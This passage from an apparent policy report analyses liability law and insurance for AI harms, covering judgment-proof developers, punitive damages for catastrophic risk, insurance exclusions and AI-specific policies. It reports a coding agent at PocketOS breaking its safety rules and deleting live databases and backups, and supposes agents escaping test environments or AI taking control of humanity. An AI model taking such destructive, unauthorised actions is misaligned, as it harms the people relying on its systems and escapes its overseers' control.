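Causation is harder to establish when several companies have worked on the same system. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a copy of a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If the model misdiagnoses a patient, the university may be liable, but he doubts that any court would hold the original developer strictly liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. Courts have been similarly reluctant to hold companies liable for a sound component that somebody else builds into a defective product. In a catastrophe, this approach could leave victims suing a small software firm or a hospital while the company with the most money escapes liability.

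### Misuse by somebody else

A terrorist who uses a model to attack a power grid is liable for the damage but is very unlikely to be able to pay for it. The developer may be the only defendant worth suing, but American courts are wary of holding sellers liable for their customers' crimes. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether buyers have a driving licence. The American Law Institute's restatement likewise attributes the danger of guns to their improper use, not their sale.

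Ramakrishnan thinks this caution is often right. He describes a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Making the developer pay merely because it released the model would discourage companies from offering good programming lessons. This argument is much weaker for a model that designs new pathogens on request, since few members of the public have an innocent use for that.

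Some people in the industry would exempt makers of general-purpose models from all liability for misuse, a position Ramakrishnan calls "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". A developer can be careless about misuse in familiar ways, such as releasing a model without available safeguards or letting thieves copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ramakrishnan leaves open how far the duty to guard against misuse should extend, so victims of a large AI-assisted attack could not be confident of winning in court.

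### Losses without physical damage

The rule against recovering purely financial losses, already a problem for Hugging Face, could defeat most of the claims after a large outage. Suppose faulty code from an AI agent takes a card-payment network offline for a week. The network's contract with the AI vendor probably caps how much the network can claim. The shops that lose a week's sales have no contract with the vendor and no damaged property, so in most states they could not recover in negligence. Courts adopted the rule partly because one mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money.

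This especially limits what liability can do about economic catastrophes. In the worst case that Trout and colleagues describe, lost output far exceeds the direct damage, and much of that loss would fall on businesses in the same position as the shops.

Ramakrishnan proposes a partial exception that would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Customers defrauded by an AI sales agent could then sue, but the shops still could not if the outage came from an ordinary bug. He also suggests a duty based on what consumers and outsiders can clearly expect of a safe model. That might let the shops sue, but it would also bring back the worry about unlimited claims.

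### When the damages exceed the company's assets

Even if the victims overcome these obstacles and win, a judgment-proof developer, meaning one whose assets are smaller than the damages it owes, cannot pay them in full. Such a developer also has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets, because it cannot lose more than it has. Scholars such as Steven Shavell and Kyle Logue have long studied this problem.

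Society's expected loss is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the harm. The company's expected liability is the same probability multiplied by the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $300 million a year would halve that risk. The precaution would cut society's expected loss by $500 million a year but the developer's expected liability by only $50 million, so liability alone would not give the developer a financial reason to take it.

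| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the precaution | $500 million | $50 million |
| Yearly saving from the precaution | $500 million | $50 million |
| Saving after paying the $300 million cost | gain of $200 million | loss of $250 million |

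The precaution is well worth the money for society but not for the developer, which would recoup the cost only if it had at least $600 billion to lose.

Cristian Trout, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong evidence that companies respond to this incentive, drawn from studies of environmental liability such as Judson Boomhower's work on oil and gas drilling. He also notes a complication identified by the economist T. Randolph Beard. If a disaster bankrupts a company, any money it had saved by skipping safety measures would go to victims, so safety effectively costs the company slightly less than the amount it spends. The discount is tiny when the disaster is unlikely, and in the example it is about $150,000 a year on a $300 million precaution.

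Strict liability can make the incentive problem worse. A strictly liable developer pays whether or not it took the precaution, so the precaution saves it only $50 million. Under negligence, a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing, so it would save the whole $100 million. This fits Ramakrishnan's view that strict liability probably gives worse incentives "in the shadow of insolvency". But negligence has this advantage only if a court would recognise the precaution as part of reasonable care, which victims may be unable to prove. Even then, saving $100 million does not justify spending $300 million on the precaution.

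### How much frontier developers could pay

In December 2025, Trout asked whether frontier developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, because each has net assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. Their main assets are software, know-how and staff, and in California, where much of the industry works, staff can leave for a competitor because the state does not enforce non-compete clauses.

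OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they would have needed investors to put in more money straight after a disaster. Trout rated xAI safer, partly because Elon Musk backs it, although shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts.

These figures date from around mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion. Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July 2026 (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). In September, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*). A $20 billion liability would be less than 2% of that valuation, so both companies would now have a much better chance of passing Trout's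 test.

A company's valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect. It reflects the profits investors expect, and a disaster large enough to produce a $20 billion judgment might also lead a government to withdraw the model those profits depend on. If the company went bankrupt, lenders with security over its data centres would usually be paid before accident victims.

Trout's test also covers only losses up to market scale. A $1 trillion judgment would exceed the net assets of every company he considered, including the four giants, so all of them would be judgment-proof in a societal-scale disaster.

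Trout nevertheless concludes, contradicting his earlier work, that developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe is not the main reason to expect them to take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash. He thinks competition matters more, because developers win customers by fixing everyday errors but very few by preventing rare disasters, and a start-up that is losing money has more reason to fear falling behind than being sued. His point about Altman and Musk rests on intuition, but his argument about competition does not depend on that point. If he is right, larger damages would change developers' behaviour less than the table implies.

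### Harms that no court could compensate

Some catastrophes would make it impossible to collect damages from even the richest company. Nobody could sue after human extinction, or after an AI system had taken control of humanity. If government collapsed, survivors would have claims but no court to hear them and no officials to seize a developer's assets. The developer's expected liability for these outcomes is therefore zero, whatever their probability. In the worked example, a precaution that prevented only human extinction would save the developer nothing, even if the developer had ten times the assets.

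Liability could still reduce such risks indirectly. Trout observes that if smaller catastrophes and existential ones tend to have the same causes, measures against the smaller ones should help with both. Weil's proposal depends on this overlap in causes.

### Weil's remedy

Weil would add punitive damages to strict liability, which would spare victims from having to prove carelessness. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil wants to use them to charge a developer for a risk it took, even though the worst outcome did not happen. According to his follow-up article, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause.

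Suppose the developer in the earlier example tests its agents in a poorly secured environment. Each year there is a 0.1% chance that an agent escapes and causes a disaster that no court could compensate, with harm valued at $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. There is also a 10% chance each year that an agent escapes and does $50 million of damage to another company.

When the smaller accident happens, the court orders the developer to pay $50 million in compensation and $10 billion in punitive damages. It chooses $10 billion because a 10% chance of paying that sum costs the developer an expected $1 billion a year, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. If better security costs $300 million a year and halves both risks, the developer now has a reason to buy it, because it saves about $500 million a year in expected damages.

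Weil would allow these punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uncompensable risk. Better security for test environments would do both. Stopping a chatbot from inventing refund policies would not reduce the uncompensable risk, so a customer like the one in the Air Canada case would receive only ordinary compensation.

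Weil (2024) would prefer legislatures to announce these rules before the first accident, because courts can decide only the cases that reach them. If AI advances very quickly, the early cases might end too late to influence anyone. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also discusses putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund and requiring developers to carry liability insurance.

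### Objections to the remedy

Ramakrishnan objects to the strict liability half of the plan. American courts have generally applied the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to people who sell them. The American Law Institute's modern version also excludes activities in common use, so the doctrine may fit AI development less well as more companies build dangerous models.

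Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, although much of the benefit goes to other people. A developer that had to pay whenever somebody misused information about medicine doses might make its model refuse to discuss doses at all. Weil answers that governments should subsidise beneficial AI directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about doses, because the developer would receive it either way and could still avoid liability by having the model refuse.

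Ramakrishnan is convincing about everyday harms, but a legislature could limit strict liability to dangerous capabilities. He doubts that anyone could sensibly decide which capabilities count as dangerous. The ability to find flaws in complicated software, for instance, is useful to both attackers and defenders.

The punitive damages would be an even bigger legal change. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for them, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing an award on harm that never occurred. He believes courts have the power to change both rules but thinks legislation is more likely.

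Legislation might not be enough, because the US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation, and it reflects harm that nobody has suffered. A legislature might have to collect the money as a tax or fee instead.

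Somebody would also have to estimate the risk. Weil calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge" but points out that every policy on AI risk rests on some estimate, even if nobody states it. He would let a jury, with help from experts, choose any figure that a reasonable person could have reached. This only partly answers the objection, because a regulator can require better security after deciding that it is probably worth the cost, whereas Weil's formula makes the punitive award proportional to the estimate. If the experts' estimates of the yearly risk ranged from 0.01% to 1%, the award in the example could be anything from $1 billion to $100 billion.

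The need for a smaller accident to happen first is a harder problem to solve. If the yearly chance of the smaller accident were 1% instead of 10%, the punitive award would have to be $100 billion, which is everything the developer owns. At any lower probability, the developer could not pay the full award, and this inability to pay would weaken the remedy that Weil designed to overcome it. He accepts that his plan would not work well if developers expect few near misses. He proposes compulsory insurance partly for this reason, because a developer would have to persuade a cautious insurer before training or releasing a model.

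Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger. Weil acknowledges this and would tie the size of the award closely to how much preventing the small accidents also reduces the large danger.

The Hugging Face intrusion resembles the near misses he has in mind, but none of the resulting lawsuits seeks compensation for Hugging Face's losses. Punitive damages cannot deter anyone if the victims of near misses would rather negotiate than sue.

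Ramakrishnan also worries more broadly that relying on lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating dangers, because an investigation creates documents that plaintiffs can later use against them. Weil's formula could strengthen the incentive not to look, because a jury would use a developer's internal estimate of the chance of catastrophe to help set the punitive award. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong.

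### Other ways to close the gap

The disagreement is partly about how large a role liability should play. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave it a supporting role, mainly filling gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the underlying problem of developers imposing risks on other people.

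A theoretical model by Chen et al. gives each side some support. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving AI products too much autonomy and leave society better off. This approach resembles Weil's plan. But when companies can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability alone cannot produce the best outcome, and regulation can do better.

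In a 2025 paper and an article for Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes a different arrangement called shared residual liability. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He argues that regulators cannot keep up with the technology. For example, a rule that applies only to models above a certain size soon misses smaller models that have become just as dangerous. Rival developers understand the technology better than regulators do, and his plan would give them a financial reason to care about one another's safety.

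Suppose there are five developers with $100 billion each, and one of them causes the $1 trillion disaster. Victims could now collect $500 billion instead of $100 billion. The careless developer's own incentive would not change, because it still could not lose more than it has. The new pressure would come from its four rivals, each of which would expect to lose $100 million a year because of the danger that developer creates. Halving the risk would save the five companies $250 million a year together, which is less than the $300 million cost. With a sixth company of the same size, the group would break even.

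The rivals would also need a way to inspect the careless developer and make it change, which could require sharing trade secrets and might raise antitrust problems. A single disaster could bankrupt the whole industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. The American nuclear industry already has a similar pooling arrangement, but it caps what each operator can owe.

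## What ordinary business insurance covers, leaves unstated or excludes

Most AI losses are far too small to need an industry-wide pool. When a hiring tool rejects older applicants or a chatbot invents a refund policy, the business that used the system and its existing insurers usually pay. Few of these insurance policies mention AI, so whether they cover a loss depends on definitions that insurers wrote for other kinds of accidents.

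### How a policy covers AI without mentioning it

A liability policy usually grants broad coverage and then lists exceptions. General liability policies cover "occurrences" (roughly, accidents), and directors' policies cover "wrongful acts". National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that this coverage extends to new causes of harm unless the policy excludes them. If a warehouse robot breaks a visitor's leg, a policy that never mentions AI covers the injury just as it would if a forklift driver had caused it.

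Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI exposure falls under silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Silent policies often pay, so this does not mean that insurers would refuse 90% of AI claims. The estimate also leaves out losses that nobody insures, so the insured share of all AI losses may be below 90%. Trout and colleagues give the same figure, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), though they may be repeating Aon's. PYMNTS adds that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and see them as marketing for new AI products.

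When a policy doesn't mention AI, a customer may have to fight for payment, and an insurer may have to pay for a risk it never charged for. Baiju Devani of Armilla, which sells AI insurance, told Carrier Management (2026) of "a growing gap between what insurers intend to cover and what they actually cover". That gap helps customers as long as courts enforce the policy's wording rather than the insurer's intent.

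### What each kind of policy would probably pay

General liability insurance pays when a business injures outsiders, damages their property or, in some cases, libels them. It would probably pay the robot's victim. Two existing clauses make payment less certain in other cases. Most general liability policies exclude professional services, so a clinic's insurer could refuse a patient's claim over an AI diagnosis. Another article in the National Law Review warns that an insurer can also deny there was an accident, because the business deployed the AI system on purpose.

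In February 2026 a Delaware court ruled that Meta's liability insurers did not have to defend it against lawsuits over young people's addiction to social media, because the complaints described deliberate design choices and not accidents. An insurer that has no duty to defend will usually have no duty to pay damages either, since the duty to defend is normally broader. The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI also challenge how the companies designed their products, so the companies' insurers could cite the Meta ruling. A developer could respond that a defect it failed to notice is an accident, even though it designed the rest of the product deliberately.

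Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, pays clients for mistakes in a service. Suppose an AI note-taker invents a detail in a patient's record, the doctor misses it, and the patient dies. The National Law Review article on AI agents treats this as ordinary malpractice, which the policy should cover. It describes coverage as less certain if the false note automatically fills in a prescription, because the insurer could argue that no professional provided the service.

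The technology version of this insurance covers software vendors, so it is the obvious policy for a company that sells a faulty AI system. The buyer may have less protection. Ryan Griffin, who places cyber insurance, writes in Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026) that businesses are mostly uninsured when an AI tool fails to perform as promised.

Cyber insurance pays for the consequences of hacking and data breaches. Leading cyber insurers now publish endorsements confirming that this includes attacks that use AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. These endorsements often carry a sublimit, a smaller cap on one kind of loss within the policy, so a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies may also pay nothing for a wrong answer from a model that is working normally.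 An insurance specialist in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* asks whether an injury caused by an AI program belongs under general liability or cyber insurance, and says that some losses do not fit neatly into either.

Directors and officers insurance pays when shareholders or regulators pursue a company's leaders. It could cover a claim that the board bought an unsafe system or exaggerated what the company's AI could do, but it would not ultimately cover a deliberate lie. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) regard false claims about AI as an old problem because private insurers have never covered knowing misrepresentation.

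Mergers create another gap. David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps companies recover insurance money, explains in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) that an acquired company usually has one directors' policy for conduct before the merger and another for conduct after it. Each may exclude a claim that involves both periods, so neither might pay if a shareholder claims that managers hid an AI defect from before the merger until months after it.

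Employment practices insurance pays when employees or job applicants allege discrimination, so it is the natural policy for an employer with a biased hiring tool. It fits *Mobley v. Workday* less well because Derek Mobley applied for jobs with Workday's customers, not Workday. A vendor like Workday would probably claim on its technology errors policy, which may restrict cover for discrimination.

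Crime insurance pays for theft and fraud. In 2024, criminals used a deepfake video call to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to send them about $25 million. The employee made the transfer willingly, but crime policies often require the fraud to have caused the loss "directly". Leung and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI-generated content counts as a direct communication. They also note that a deepfake endorsement may pay for the company's response but leave the stolen money to the crime policy. Some newer cyber endorsements also cover the transfer.

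### A deleted database with no intruder

In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted the company's live databases in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent had broken its safety rules and used an access token, a kind of digital key, that gave it too many permissions. No outsider was involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

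A company in this position has losses of its own, such as the cost of rebuilding its records, and may also owe its customers money. Typical business policies would treat these losses as follows.

| Policy | What the company might claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Restoring the data, and lost income | Nobody broke in |
| Technology errors | Compensation owed to customers | It does not pay for the company's own losses |
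| General liability | Compensation owed to customers | Standard wording does not treat data as tangible property |
| Property | Restoring the data | There was no physical damage |
| Crime | Restoring the data | There was no thief |

The technology errors policy should help with customers' claims if it has no AI exclusion. Whether the company can recover its own losses depends on its cyber policy. Cyber insurers commonly pay after unauthorised access to a computer system, but the agent used a valid token. The company could compare its agent to a rogue employee, since Griffin treats sabotage by malicious staff as an ordinary cyber event even though staff also have valid passwords. The insurer could reply that the agent made a mistake without malice.

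The company would have a stronger claim if its policy also included system failure cover, which some cyber insurers offer for outages that do not involve an attack. This cover can extend to an employee accidentally deleting a database, and an AI agent's mistake is similar. Even then, a sublimit could leave most of the loss with the company. If recovery cost $2 million and the policy paid at most $500,000 for AI losses, the company would bear at least $1.5 million.

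The insurer might also check what the company said when it applied for the policy. Underwriters, who decide which customers to insure and on what terms, now ask for evidence such as rules for human approval of AI actions. Halbreich warns that the answers can become warranties, and an insurer can deny a claim if a warranty turns out to be untrue. If a company had stated that a person approved every deletion, nine seconds of unsupervised deletion would be good evidence that the statement was untrue.

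### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements that exclude claims arising out of generative AI from general liability cover.

| Form | What it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
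| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes libel and some invasions of privacy. If a shop's chatbot libelled a rival, either of the first two forms would exclude the claim from coverage. If the chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off toxic gas, CG 40 47 would exclude her injury claim but CG 40 48 would not.

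All three forms apply only to generative AI, so a simpler system that scores prescriptions as safe or dangerous might fall outside them. An AI agent is harder to classify because it runs on a generative model but causes harm through its actions. Hindustan Times reports that Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for agentic AI. The phrase "arising out of" makes the current forms broader than they look, because AI need not be the only cause of the harm. Leung and colleagues judge that only three of the 55 AI threats they study clearly fall within the published ISO wording, but they expect it to apply more widely in practice.

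W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional policies. It removes cover for claims arising out of "any actual or alleged use" of AI by "any person or entity". CSIS points out that the insurer could invoke it whenever a plaintiff alleged, however weakly, that AI was involved. Berkley's definition of AI, quoted in Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), takes in any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include an email spam filter.

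Small differences in wording can determine whether a claim is covered. Hamilton Select, another insurer, excludes professional claims that involve the use of generative AI "by the insured". Suppose an accountant relies on a sales forecast that a client wrote with a chatbot, and investors later sue the accountant. Berkley's wording could exclude the claim, but Hamilton's would not, because the accountant did not use the chatbot.

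Very broad wording can also work against the insurer. American courts generally read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguity in the customer's favour. A customer could argue that an exclusion broad enough to cover predictive text has no clear meaning. Jones Day suggests that businesses ask the insurer, before any dispute arises, to delete phrases such as "in any way involving" and to exempt incidental uses of AI.

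An exclusion in the primary policy can remove cover throughout a tower, because excess insurers usually adopt the primary policy's wording. They may also add exclusions of their own. The pharmacy chain with $50 million of cover and an $80 million award against it would pay $30 million itself if no insurer excluded AI. If the primary insurer excludes AI and the others adopt its wording, the chain must pay the whole $80 million. If only the lower excess insurer excludes AI, the chain loses $15 million of cover and must pay $45 million, provided the upper insurer still pays once the chain has filled the gap.

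### How many exclusions are in force

After a state approves an exclusion, the insurer can still decide whether to attach it to a particular customer's policy, and the customer can try to negotiate it away. The published numbers mostly describe filings and approvals rather than exclusions in force.

CSIS, for example, counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of the year, an average of about 48 per state. The same insurance group can file the same form through several subsidiaries in dozens of states, so the total doesn't show how many insurers filed exclusions or how many customers have lost cover.

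The approval rate comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported in April that states had approved more than 80% of requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* says the requests came from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. Regulators therefore seldom blocked some of the largest insurers, but the rate may not hold for the whole market.

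Some insurers with permission to exclude AI are not doing so. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion, and a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically.

Evidence on how widely insurers use AI exclusions is thin and inconsistent. PYMNTS reports that exclusions began taking effect in January. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the broker Willis found that professional liability insurers moved from silence on AI to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions between January 2025 and January 2026. Yet Griffin wrote in July that professional, cyber and directors' policies had no AI exclusions, which Berkley's form shows was an overstatement. But the broker Gallagher still described most policies as silent in an article it updated in November, so the change Willis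 found has probably not reached most of the market.

Counting exclusions would also miss some of the reductions in AI cover. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing cover through revised definitions, application questions and changes to the basic policy form, often without an explicit AI exclusion. Properly measuring how common these restrictions are would require a sample of renewed policies, and neither insurers nor regulators appear to have published one.

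### Two maps of AI cover

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the Geneva Association report behind the insurability scores, adapts an Aon table showing how eight kinds of policy treat 14 AI risks. Of the 112 combinations, cover is available for 10, limited for 19 and excluded for 83 unless the customer adds tailored cover. CSIS reproduces the table but counts 13, 9 and 90, which does not match the Association's version.

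Most of the combinations that the table marks "excluded" pair a risk with a policy that nobody would expect to cover it. Employment practices insurance, for example, does not pay for patent infringement, with or without AI. So although three-quarters of the table is "excluded", it does not necessarily contradict Jones Day, which says that traditional policies may cover many AI losses. For a business, the more useful question is whether at least one of the eight policies covers each risk.

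| Best cover under any of the eight policies | AI risks |
|---|---|
| Available (9 risks) | Faulty products or services; copyright and trademark infringement; patent infringement; discrimination; defamation; privacy and security breaches; product recall; business interruption; breach of directors' duties |
| Limited (2 risks) | Bodily injury; damage to tangible property |
| Excluded (3 risks) | Loss of financial assets; market manipulation; autonomous weapons |

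A business that bought all eight policies could therefore have some cover for 11 of the 14 risks. One of the other three is loss of financial assets. According to the table, the business would need a crime policy for that, which is not among the eight.

The table shows little cover for the bodily injury and property damage that a serious accident would cause. General liability, product liability and cyber policies provide limited cover, and the other five provide none. The table also predates the ISO forms that now let insurers restrict general and product liability cover. Many small businesses do not hold all eight policies.

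In May 2026, Leung and colleagues made a more detailed comparison of 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 AI-specific products or endorsements, six traditional lines and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents, using language models to help find and check sources. They marked 243 as covered, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. For the other 969, the insurance was irrelevant to the threat or the public evidence was too thin.

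Covered combinations make up 53% of those with any visible position, but this figure is a poor guide to ordinary insurance because six of the AI-specific products account for 165 of the 243 covered combinations. The coders also accepted an insurer's marketing as proof of cover, so a product page that promised to cover "hallucination" was enough. Leung and colleagues therefore call their count an upper bound, and say that a stricter test based on actual contracts would find far fewer covered combinations. They coded Berkley's exclusion as removing cover for 39 of the 55 threats.

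Kenneally disputes that existing policies are sufficient, and finds that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave businesses exposed to significant AI harms. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also considers hallucinations, algorithmic bias and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) to be outside standard policies.

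Much of this disagreement arises because Jones Day starts with the injury and Gallagher Re starts with the technical failure. If a hallucination kills a patient, Jones Day treats the claim as malpractice. Under Gallagher Re's approach, a hallucination that only leads a company into a bad business decision may not be covered by any policy. Both sides also have commercial interests. Jones Day's article is advice for policyholders, who benefit from a broad reading of old policies, while Gallagher Re wrote its report with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which sells AI insurance.

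### Claims already made

Businesses have already recovered money for AI losses. In a 2026 Gallagher survey, a fifth of insurance professionals said their clients had suffered AI-related losses or made claims. Of those, just over half reported full cover, 44% partial cover and 3% none.

These figures suggest that traditional insurance has so far worked better than the exclusions imply, but they are a weak guide to the future. The survey asked professionals what they knew about their clients, so it could miss losses that clients never mentioned, and the published results do not show how large the losses were. Many of the claims probably arose under policies written before the new exclusions took effect.

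RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared AI incidents with lawsuits and found that misinformation dominates the incidents, while lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. A company that insures against the failures it reads about most often may therefore lack cover for the claim it is most likely to face in court. The Geneva Association's table lists general liability cover for copyright claims as limited, and a business would need media or intellectual property insurance for fuller protection.

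The cover insurers advertise does not closely match recorded incidents either. Leung and colleagues report that a companion study matched their map to 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which caused none of the recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. But incident databases undercount quiet failures such as drift, because a model that slowly becomes less accurate rarely makes the news.

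### Whether insurers should exclude AI

In October 2026, Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage arm of Marsh, wrote to leading insurers to oppose AI exclusions. He called them a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, said it would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposed an exclusion. Studer also accepted that agents and autonomous decisions create some new risks that brokers, insurers and clients need to work out together.

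Insurers say they never agreed to cover this risk and cannot yet measure it. AIG told regulators that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase. US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo figures cited by CSIS. That growth started from a low base, and the number of lawsuits does not show how much insurers will pay.

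The insurers' stronger argument for excluding AI is that they lack the information to price it. A Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that underwriters collect little data on how customers use AI. Without that data, an insurer cannot charge a hospital that lets AI prescribe drugs more than one that uses AI to schedule cleaners. If insurers excluded AI from ordinary policies and sold the cover separately, they could ask each hospital how it uses AI and set a price to match.

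This argument supports narrow exclusions better than broad ones. An insurer that excludes injuries caused by AI prescribing has identified a risk that it could study and price. Excluding every claim with an alleged connection to AI also excludes ordinary malpractice by a doctor who used dictation software. Marsh's warning about disputes is most convincing for these broad exclusions, because the parties would still argue about cover, but over whether AI contributed to the harm.

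Separate cover also has to be available at a reasonable price. Otherwise the exclusion leaves the loss with the business, or with the people harmed if the business cannot pay. Marsh's advice to look elsewhere depends on finding an insurer that has not added the exclusion. AIG, Chubb, Travelers and dozens of others can still offer policies without it, but they have all asked regulators for permission to add it.

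## Insurance sold specifically for AI, and how much of it can be bought

A business whose ordinary insurer excludes AI can try to buy the missing cover separately. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover written specifically for AI since 2018. Most rival products date from 2024 or later. The products differ mainly in their trigger, the event that obliges the insurer to pay.

Leung and colleagues class three of the newer sellers, Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), as managing general agents. These agents design the policies, choose the customers and set the prices, while established insurers pay the claims. Many of those insurers operate at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates each take a share of a risk.

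### Policies for models that underperform

Munich Re's product, aiSure, pays when a model performs worse than its seller promised. Suppose a software company guarantees a bank that its model will value 95% of houses to within 10% of their sale price. If it does so for only 90% over the year, the software company owes the bank compensation, and aiSure reimburses the software company, even if there was no hack or outage. Dennis Bertram of Mosaic, an insurer that sells a version of aiSure, told The Royal Gazette, a Bermudian newspaper, that the threshold depends on the model and its vendor's guarantee. Businesses can also insure models they build for themselves, and Munich Re gives the example of a bank that wants to replace its property valuers with AI.

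A Munich Re spokesman put the highest limit at $50 million (Hindustan Times). Mosaic's version offers AI developers and vendors up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*).

Munich Re recommends this kind of cover for frequent, small losses and contrasts it with policies against catastrophes. This is partly because of the trigger. A medical model that gives one lethal answer in a million could kill somebody and still meet a 95% accuracy target that year, in which case the policy would not pay. A general-purpose chatbot is hard to insure this way because it has no single task on which to set a target.

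### Policies for lawsuits, errors and rogue agents

Testudo's policy pays legal costs and damages when outsiders bring claims over a generative AI system's output. Atrium announced that it and QBE had joined another insurer, Apollo, in backing the policy, and that the limit had risen to $9.25 million per customer. According to American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*, Testudo says its cover aligns with Verisk's exclusion for general liability policies. So a shop that loses cover for its chatbot under that exclusion could buy it back. Testudo sets the price partly by studying existing AI lawsuits.

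The policy is for businesses that use generative AI. Testudo would not yet insure companies that sell generative AI or customise foundation models, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big "I", an American insurance agents' association. Its stated reason was that technology errors policies already cover vendors. In the pharmacy example, the chain could apply for the policy, but the company that sold it the prescription checker could not.

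Armilla focuses on AI errors, including hallucinations. According to GARP (2025), a risk managers' association, Armilla sells a performance guarantee for vendors, backed by a group of reinsurers, and liability insurance for businesses that deploy AI. The liability policy now pays up to $25 million and has wider cover for generative AI and agents, according to FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M*. Leung and colleagues name Chaucer and Axis Capital as its insurers.

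AIUC ties insurance to certification. According to Fortune (2025), the scheme has a written standard for AI agents, independent auditors try to make each agent leak data or act dangerously, and the price of the policy depends on how safe the agent proves to be. The policy can protect both the vendor and its customers, for example when a sales agent exposes personal details or an assistant misquotes tax rules.

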